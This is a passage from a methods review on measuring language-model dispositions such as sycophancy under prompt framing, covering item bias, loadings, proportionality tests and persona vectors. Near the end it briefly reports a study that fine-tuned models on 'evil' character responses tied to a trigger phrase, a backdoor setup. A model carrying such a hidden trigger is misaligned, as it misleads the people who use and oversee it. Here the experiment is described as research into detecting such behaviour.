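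Including DIF also improved predictions on held-out data. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the full model scored 0.940, compared with 0.888 without the DIF term. Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in DIF, though six severe mistranslations were among the most extreme cases. Scoring may also have contributed, since judge models disagreed on 17.7% of responses for the 100 largest effects, compared with 9.8% for the rest.

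The equation lets each configuration shift by its own amount in each language, but it assumes that an item's DIF is the same for all of them. It has no counterpart to $\omega_{jm}$, the term a researcher would most want when making a claim about which models share an effect. If a translation confused only the Grok configurations, the effect would be split between the DIF for every configuration and the error.

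Zhang and colleagues chose ten runs per item after simulating answers that all depended on one factor. The first principal component explained only 24% of the variance with a single run, compared with 73% with ten runs and more than 85% with 30. If a framing study runs each question only once, random variation in the answers could therefore look like the lack of a common disposition.

### Translated benchmarks

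*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) looked for DIF in translated benchmarks. It tested 102 models on 250 mathematics problems from MGSM in 11 languages, and 103 models on 400 questions from Global MMLU in seven. Its anchors were the quarter of items whose difficulty ranking changed least across languages. It then tested whether each remaining item was harder or easier than its English version, after allowing for the overall difficulty of the language.

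| Benchmark | Items with significant DIF | Range across languages | Average size of shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| MGSM | 48.3% | 34% to 63% | 1.14 logits |
| Global MMLU | 31.8% | 21% to 69% | 1.50 logits |

Across both benchmarks, the average item's chance of a correct answer shifted by about 22 percentage points, and by about 38 points among the flagged items. These averages ignore the direction of the shift, so random error makes them larger. For a problem that half of 102 models solve, the standard error of the difference between two languages is at least 0.28 logits, and error alone would produce an average shift of about 0.22 logits, much less than the observed 1.14. But the error grows quickly for items that nearly all models get right or wrong. This error could also help explain why Global MMLU had larger shifts but fewer significant ones.

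Dhar and colleagues tested only for uniform DIF because item discrimination varied too much between languages for them to find anchors for a non-uniform test. On MGSM, agreement between languages on how items ranked was 0.54 for difficulty and 0.19 for discrimination, on a scale from 0 to 1. All the models had fewer than 20 billion parameters. Many were probably related, so there were fewer independent respondents than models.

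Translation replaces every word of an item, whereas a framing usually adds a sentence or two, so these percentages do not predict the results of framing studies. They do show that an item can keep its intended meaning and still become much harder or easier for language models. This happened even with mathematics problems, where the correct answer is the same in every language.

### Reading a flagged item

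A significance test for DIF is only a starting point, and the first thing to check is how many tests the researcher ran. Six items and three models give 18 tests. If no item has DIF and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm at the 5% level is 60%. Dhar and colleagues used the *Benjamini–Hochberg* correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged items. It sorts the $n$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is at most its rank times 0.05/$n$, and flags that result and all those before it. If the four smallest of 18 p-values are 0.0004, 0.002, 0.006 and 0.012, their limits are 0.0028, 0.0056, 0.0083 and 0.0111. The fourth p-value exceeds its limit, so only the first three results are flagged, unless a later p-value is within its own limit.

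The size of the DIF matters more than the p-value. Researchers should report it in percentage points as well as logits, because the conversion between the two depends on the baseline rate. Labels such as "large" also need care. Zeinfeld and colleagues used a common rule that DIF is large when the odds at least double or halve, but *Refining Effect-Size Measures and Classification for Differential Item Functioning* (2026) warns that different detection methods can lead to different conclusions about the same item. Wallin and Huang advise against using one method's cut-offs with another.

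Someone then has to read the item and work out why it reacted. In the chemistry study, two experts found that the items favouring students often depended on diagrams or subtle wording, while those favouring chatbots followed formal rules. These explanations are plausible, but the experts knew the direction of each item's DIF beforehand and did not examine any unflagged items, which may have had the same features. A better procedure is to mix flagged items with unflagged ones and ask readers to predict which would react to the framing. Explanations can also be tested by experiment with new items. If the antibiotics item reacted because agreement is comforting, a new claim with a comforting answer should react as well.

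The researcher should also recompute the framing effect without the flagged items. Under the wording explanation, removing the claims about antibiotics, the mole and knuckles takes P's average effect from 20 points to zero. An effect that remains after this step could still come from an artifact that affects all items equally. A genuine effect can also shrink. Under the disposition explanation, an analysis that ignored loadings might flag the mole and knuckles items because they move the most, and removing them would cut the effect from 20 points to 16.

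Dropping items can also change what the test measures. Without the three health claims, the constructed test covers only geography and the brain, so its results no longer support conclusions about health advice, where an anxious user is most likely to want reassurance. In the antidepressant trials, the effect was −0.38 logits on a six-item subscale of core symptoms and −0.20 on the full scale, so a researcher could nearly double the apparent benefit by dropping the other 11 items.

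The decision to keep an item depends on whether the reason for its DIF is part of the construct. In a study of sycophancy in general, a special willingness to comfort people about their health may well be part of it, and deleting the health items would remove some of the behaviour under study. In a study of indifference to facts, comforting answers contaminate the measurement. When it is unclear whether the reason belongs to the construct, the researcher can keep the item but give it separate parameters under each prompt, and report the latent shift with and without this adjustment.

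## Testing whether an intervention acts through the disposition

Estimating separate parameters for an item with DIF keeps that item from distorting the latent shift. But the shift supports a claim about a disposition only if the framing moved the other scores by moving that disposition. This requires the *exclusion assumption* that the intervention affects the observed scores only through the latent variable. Stoetzer, Zhou and Steenbergen (2025) warn in *Causal Inference With Latent Outcomes* that researchers often overlook this assumption.

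### Effects in proportion to loadings

In the measurement model, a framing that satisfies the assumption leaves the intercepts and loadings alone. The contrast on item $j$ is then $\lambda_j \Delta$, and dividing each contrast by its loading gives the same number for every item:

$$\frac{\text{contrast}_j}{\lambda_j} = \frac{\text{contrast}_k}{\lambda_k} = \Delta$$

The same holds for broader outcomes, such as an average over many items. Suppose a researcher measures P's endorsement of false claims in three ways. P replies in free text, which a judge model scores. P also answers a multiple-choice question, which the researcher scores by exact match. Finally, P edits a leaflet containing a false claim, and a program checks whether the claim remains. The free-text outcome has a loading of 1, so the disposition is on the same scale as that outcome.

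| Outcome | Loading | Effect predicted by a shift of 0.20 | Observed effect | Observed effect ÷ loading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free-text reply | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.200 |
| Multiple choice | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.025 |
| Edited leaflet | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.020 |

The last two outcomes both show a shift of about 0.02, so the most likely explanation is that something else raised the free-text score by about 0.18. The judge may have scored sympathy as agreement, or the anxious wording may have changed how P phrases its replies. The data also fit a true shift of 0.20 that something suppressed in both of the other outcomes, but that requires two coincidences instead of one. A researcher could rescore the free text to test whether the judge caused the difference, then reword the prompt to test whether the wording did.

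### Estimating each loading twice

The table assumes that the researcher knows the loadings. Fu and Green (2025), in *Causal Inference for Experiments with Latent Outcomes*, estimate each one in two ways and compare the results. If $Z$ is the condition and $Y_1$ is the outcome that sets the scale, the first estimate comes from the intervention:

$$\lambda_j = \frac{\text{Cov}(Z, Y_j)}{\text{Cov}(Z, Y_1)}$$

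This is the effect on outcome $j$ divided by the effect on outcome 1. The second estimate uses a third outcome, $Y_k$, in place of the intervention:

$$\lambda_j = \frac{\text{Cov}(Y_k, Y_j)}{\text{Cov}(Y_k, Y_1)}$$

In the example, the multiple-choice outcome's loading estimated from the intervention is 0.02/0.20 = 0.10. If the disposition has a variance of 1 among respondents under the neutral prompt, the covariance between leaflet and multiple choice is 0.40, and between leaflet and free text it is 0.50. The loading estimated from these covariances is therefore 0.40/0.50 = 0.80, eight times the estimate from the intervention.

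When the estimates disagree like this, at least one assumption is wrong, but not necessarily exclusion. The first estimate requires exclusion and a nonzero effect. The second requires the outcomes' errors to be uncorrelated, and they are often correlated when outcomes share a scorer. If one judge scored both the free text and the leaflet, and its errors added 0.20 to the covariance between the two scores, the second estimate would fall to 0.40/0.70 = 0.57 even if the framing acted only through the disposition.

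When the estimates disagree, Fu and Green advise falling back on separate regressions for each outcome, which don't assume a common latent variable. The researcher would then report that the framing raised judged endorsement by 0.20 and barely changed P's choices or edits. With three outcomes, the latent model has two fewer free parameters than the separate regressions, so a standard test with two degrees of freedom can show whether it fits noticeably worse.

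Fu and Green apply the method to a field experiment by Kalla and Broockman, in which canvassers talked with voters about undocumented immigrants. Surveys of 1,578 people measured attitudes towards immigrants and views on immigration policy. After adjustment for earlier views, the full conversation shifted attitudes by 0.418 and policy views by 0.689, a ratio of 1.65. In the latent model, policy views had a loading of 1.55, so the ratio is close to what a shift in one underlying attitude would produce (p = 0.98).

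The p-value is high partly because the estimate is imprecise. A rough calculation from the published variances gives a 95% interval of about −0.4 to 0.5 for any extra movement in policy views. The test could therefore have missed a direct effect on policy views more than half as large as the whole observed effect.

Exclusion was also more plausible in that experiment than in most prompt studies. The surveys did not mention the canvassing, and participants had little reason to connect the two. A language model usually reads the framing and the question in the same prompt, so the framing can easily change how the model interprets the question. Putting an unrelated task between them might reduce this effect, but the framing would still be in the prompt.

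### The structural reading of a factor

Even when one factor explains the correlations between items, causes and effects may not work through it, though researchers often assume they do. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt (2020), in *A statistical test to reject the structural interpretation*, distinguish a *basic* factor model, in which one latent variable accounts for the correlations, from a *structural* one. In the structural model, anything that affects the items does so through the latent variable, and the items themselves cause nothing else. The difference between any two groups on each item must then be proportional to that item's loading. The groups could be prompt conditions, or people who later died and people who survived.

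VanderWeele and Vansteelandt applied this to the Satisfaction with Life Scale, which has five items and fits a single factor well. In an earlier study, high scores on four of the items were associated with a 15% to 28% lower risk of death over the next four years. The fifth item, which asks whether people would change almost nothing if they could live their lives again, had almost no relationship with mortality (risk ratio 0.98). Their test rejected proportionality in data from 12,135 people (p ≈ 10⁻¹¹).

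The result rules out a single "life satisfaction" variable that accounts for the relationship between all five items and mortality. It doesn't show that the scale is bad or identify the right causal structure, which could involve several latent variables or separate effects of the items. Dropping the fifth item might restore proportionality for mortality, but the remaining four could still violate it for another outcome.

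That test depends on estimated loadings, which can be wrong if the items' errors are correlated. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt therefore propose a second test that needs at least three groups but no loadings. It checks whether the difference between group $z$ and a reference group on item $i$ has the form

$$\alpha_i \beta_z$$

so that every group shows the same pattern across items, only stronger or weaker. They also rejected this for the life satisfaction scale, with four groups defined by survival and exercise.

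VanderWeele and Vansteelandt present this condition as equivalent to proportionality with the loadings, but it is weaker, because the $\alpha_i$ can be any numbers. Under the wording explanation in the constructed example, the anxious sentence raised endorsement of some claims and lowered it for another. If a milder sentence produced exactly half of each change, the two sentences would pass the second test even though neither acted through the disposition. Comparing several strengths of one framing is therefore a poor design for this test. A better design compares the framing with a different intervention that should move the same disposition, such as a system prompt telling the model to defer to users.

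### Item-specific effects

Few interventions will satisfy exclusion perfectly, so researchers also need a way to describe moderate violations. In the antidepressant trials, Gilbert and colleagues let the effect differ by symptom, which nearly doubled the standard error of the average. The reason is the same as for wordings. If item effects have a variance of $\sigma_\zeta^2$ and the scale has $J$ items, the variance of the average effect is approximately

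$$\frac{\sigma_\zeta^2}{J} + \text{sampling variance}$$

With a variance of 0.034 across 17 symptoms and an ordinary standard error of 0.027, the combined standard error is √(0.034/17 + 0.027²) = 0.052, the value that Gilbert and colleagues report. Even with unlimited patients, it would be 0.045. To reduce it further, researchers would need more symptoms.

The smaller standard error is right for a claim about those 17 symptoms, and the larger one for a claim about depression as other items might measure it. Similarly, in a framing study, a researcher who tests six false claims and reports an effect on "endorsement of falsehoods" is generalising to other claims and needs the larger standard error.

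Total scores can hide this variation between symptoms. The drugs lowered total scores by 0.26 standard deviations, with no significant difference between mildly and severely depressed patients, so the effect looked uniform. But the effect on the 11 symptoms outside the core subscale was only −0.11 logits, and whether a symptom was in the core subscale explained half of the variance in item effects. The choice of items can also favour one treatment over another. Gilbert and colleagues note that some other antidepressants improve sleep and appetite as side effects, so a scale with many sleep and appetite items could make them look better at treating depression.

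Item-specific effects can also make respondents seem to differ in how strongly they react. A model that rarely endorses false claims gives mixed answers only on the most believable ones, while a model that endorses them more often gives mixed answers on far-fetched ones. If a framing mainly affects believable claims, it will appear to have a larger effect on the first model, even if the latent shift is the same in both. In simulations by Gilbert and colleagues, analyses that ignored item-specific effects found false interactions of this kind, and allowing for those effects removed them. The problem was small in the antidepressant data, but it may be larger for language models because their baselines often differ widely.

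### Effects that vary among respondents

The methods above estimate an average latent shift, but respondents can also differ in how far they shift. Researchers disagree about which model to use when this happens.

Stoetzer and colleagues recommend a *hierarchical item response model*, which estimates the item parameters and the latent shift in one step. In their simulations, this model was unbiased when its assumptions held, while the usual two-step method, which scores each respondent and then compares the scores, underestimated the effect. Gilbert, in *How Measurement Affects Causal Inference*, also found that two-step methods shrink standardised effects, because measurement error inflates the standard deviation used to standardise them. If error makes up 36% of the variance in P's scores and none of the variance in Q's, the same shift will look 20% smaller in P than in Q.

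Fu and Green object that the hierarchical model assumes the same shift for every respondent. They simulated a treatment that raised everyone's latent score by 2, and the model recovered the effect. When they let individual effects vary around the same average, with a standard deviation of 1, the estimate was substantially biased.

At least part of that bias probably comes from a change of units. The hierarchical model sets the variance of the latent variable within each condition to 1. In the second simulation, the variance was 1 without the treatment and 2 with it, or 1.5 on average. Measured in standard deviations of √1.5, a shift of 2 becomes about 1.6. Letting the variance differ between conditions should therefore reduce the bias. *Causal Parameter Moderation* (2026) more broadly allows a treatment to change the latent variance and the item parameters as well as the latent mean.

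Fu and Green's own linear model avoids the problem because the average of a linear function depends only on the average of its input. Each outcome's average effect is therefore its loading times the average shift in the disposition, however much individual shifts vary. But single yes-or-no answers are not linear in the disposition, so Fu and Green suggest adding up many of them. In their simulations, the total became more nearly linear as the number of items increased from five to 20.

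Equal shifts are hard to defend when language models are the respondents, because the effect differed so much between model families in Wang and Zhang's voting study. A linear model with many items per outcome is then the safer choice, if few scores are close to 0% or 100%. With only a few yes-or-no items, a hierarchical model whose variance can differ between conditions may be better. If the two approaches give different answers, the researcher should report both.

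### Choosing outcomes for a prompt study

The proportionality test is most useful when an artifact is unlikely to affect every outcome. Multiple-choice questions with the same labels share any label bias, and essays scored by the same judge are all subject to that judge's errors. Combining choices, free text and actions, with a different scorer for each, makes it less likely that a single artifact will be mistaken for a shift in the latent variable. Fu and Green similarly recommend measuring the latent variable in different ways, so that the errors are less correlated.

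Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, show that a model's free text and actions can diverge. They altered the internal state of Qwen 2.5 7B to make it more altruistic or forgiving while it played economic games. In a game about making amends for a loss, a judge's altruism ratings tripled at the strongest setting, but the money the model gave rose by only half. In a game about trusting a partner who had betrayed the model, the model wrote about cautiously rebuilding confidence, and the judge rated its replies as more forgiving, but its choices became less forgiving and it sent less money. A study that measured only the ratings would have reported a large increase in forgiveness.

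Outcomes in different formats may not all be linear in the disposition. Fu and Green (2026), in *Nonparametric Identification and Estimation of Causal Effects on Latent Outcomes*, handle this with a *bridge function*, which converts each outcome to the scale of a benchmark outcome. If $Y_1$ is the benchmark, the bridge function $\varphi_j$ satisfies

$$E[\varphi_j(Y_j) \mid \eta] = E[Y_1 \mid \eta]$$

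In the linear model, $\varphi_j$ just divides by the loading. The general version can fit a curved relationship, but it needs more data and is less stable, so they advise starting with the linear version.

The benchmark also matters for comparisons between language models. Fu and Green simulated pairs of studies that had the same true effect and shared one of their three outcomes. When they combined each study's outcomes by principal components, a test wrongly found different effects in 24.7% of pairs. When they used the linear method with the shared outcome as the benchmark, the rate fell to 1.2%. A researcher who computes a separate principal component for P and for Q could mistake a difference in component weights for a difference in susceptibility. A shared benchmark prevents this only if it relates to the disposition in the same way in both models, which is a question of measurement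 invariance.

Held-out items provide a further check. The researcher estimates the loadings without the framing, uses some of the items to estimate the latent shift, and predicts the contrasts on the rest before looking at them. In the constructed example, the estimate of the shift comes from the claims about Sydney, the brain and the mole. The table gives the predicted and actual contrasts on the other three claims, in percentage points.

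| Held-out claim | Disposition shifts: predicted / actual | Words change the intercepts: predicted / actual | Scorer errs: predicted / actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great Wall | +15 / +15 | +22 / 0 | +15 / +20 |
| Antibiotics | +20 / +20 | +29 / +65 | +20 / +20 |
| Knuckles | +30 / +30 | +43 / −10 | +29 / +20 |

The predictions fail badly under the wording explanation. Under the scorer explanation, the largest miss is 9 points, and each contrast has a standard error of about 6 points with 100 answers per prompt. The scorer's constant error is hard to detect because the loadings range only from 0.10 to 0.30. Adding a claim with a loading near zero would help, because a latent shift would leave it unchanged while the scorer error would still add about 20 points. True claims would also help because their loadings are negative.

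### Artifacts that pass the test

An artifact passes the proportionality test if it moves every outcome in proportion to that outcome's loading. This can easily happen with yes-or-no answers. Suppose two claims have baseline endorsement rates of 20% and 50% and the same discrimination on the logit scale. A phrase that raised the log-odds of "yes" by 0.2 on both claims would add 3.4 and 5.0 percentage points without changing the disposition. A small shift in the latent disposition would produce the same pattern.

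Scoring errors can also correlate with the loadings. If a judge counts hedged replies as agreement, and anxious prompts make a model hedge most on the claims where its disposition matters most, the false increases in measured agreement will be largest on the items with the highest loadings.

A framing can also pass the test by moving a real latent variable that the researcher has misnamed, for example by mistaking general agreeableness for a disposition to endorse falsehoods. Proportional effects are evidence that the framing acts through one variable, but the researcher has to identify that variable from the content of the items.

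The proportionality test can easily miss direct effects in small studies. If the three effect estimates in the example had independent errors, each with a standard error of 0.10, the observed effects of 0.20, 0.02 and 0.01 would be compatible with proportionality (p = 0.48), and the best-fitting latent shift would be 0.12. With standard errors of 0.03, the test would reject proportionality at p < 0.001. Researchers should therefore report how large a direct effect the test could have missed.

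### Evidence from activations

Some researchers look for the disposition in a model's *activations*, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. To construct a *persona vector*, they prompt the model to display a trait and then to suppress it, and subtract the average activations in the second case from those in the first. The *projection* of a new response's activations onto this vector measures how far they point in the direction of the trait.

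Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, argue that character is a latent variable that fine-tuning can change. They trained models on responses from an "evil" character, in some cases using those responses only for prompts that contained a trigger phrase. They found that in Qwen 2.5 14B, larger projections onto the evil vector were associated with stronger evil behaviour, and that the trigger increased both. They describe this evidence as correlational. A single judge model, GPT-4.1-mini, scored all the behaviour.

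Projections are less independent evidence than they seem, because researchers usually build the vectors from prompts and judge scores. Sun and Zhang used GPT-4.1-mini both to select the responses that defined their altruism vector and to rate altruism in the games, which they acknowledge may be circular. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) also built trait vectors from contrasting system prompts and kept only traits for which a judge's scores differed enough. If the judge scores sympathy as agreement, a vector built this way may also mix the two.

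A projection can also reflect the text of a prompt instead of the model's behaviour. *Neural Transparency* (2025) computes trait scores from the last token of the system prompt, before the model has written anything. Words about anxiety in the prompt could change the score even if the model's answers stayed the same.

Intervening on the activations gives stronger evidence. When Sun and Zhang added the altruism vector to a model's activations, the model's average gift in a game about sharing $100 rose from $15 to as much as $55, so the vector can affect choices. Strongly subtracting the vector also increased the gift, though it should have reduced it if the vector were a single scale from selfish to altruistic. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) likewise treats such vectors as summaries of a model's representations rather than complete accounts of the mechanism.

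A vector that can change behaviour may play no part in how a framing works. To test whether it does, a researcher could build the vector from conversations unrelated to the framing, measure how far the framed prompt moves the projection onto it, and cancel that movement while the model answers. If this removed the effects on choices and actions, and cancelling equally large movements in other directions did not, that would be good evidence that the framing acts through whatever the vector represents. If the effects remained, the framing might bypass the disposition, or the vector might capture only part of it.
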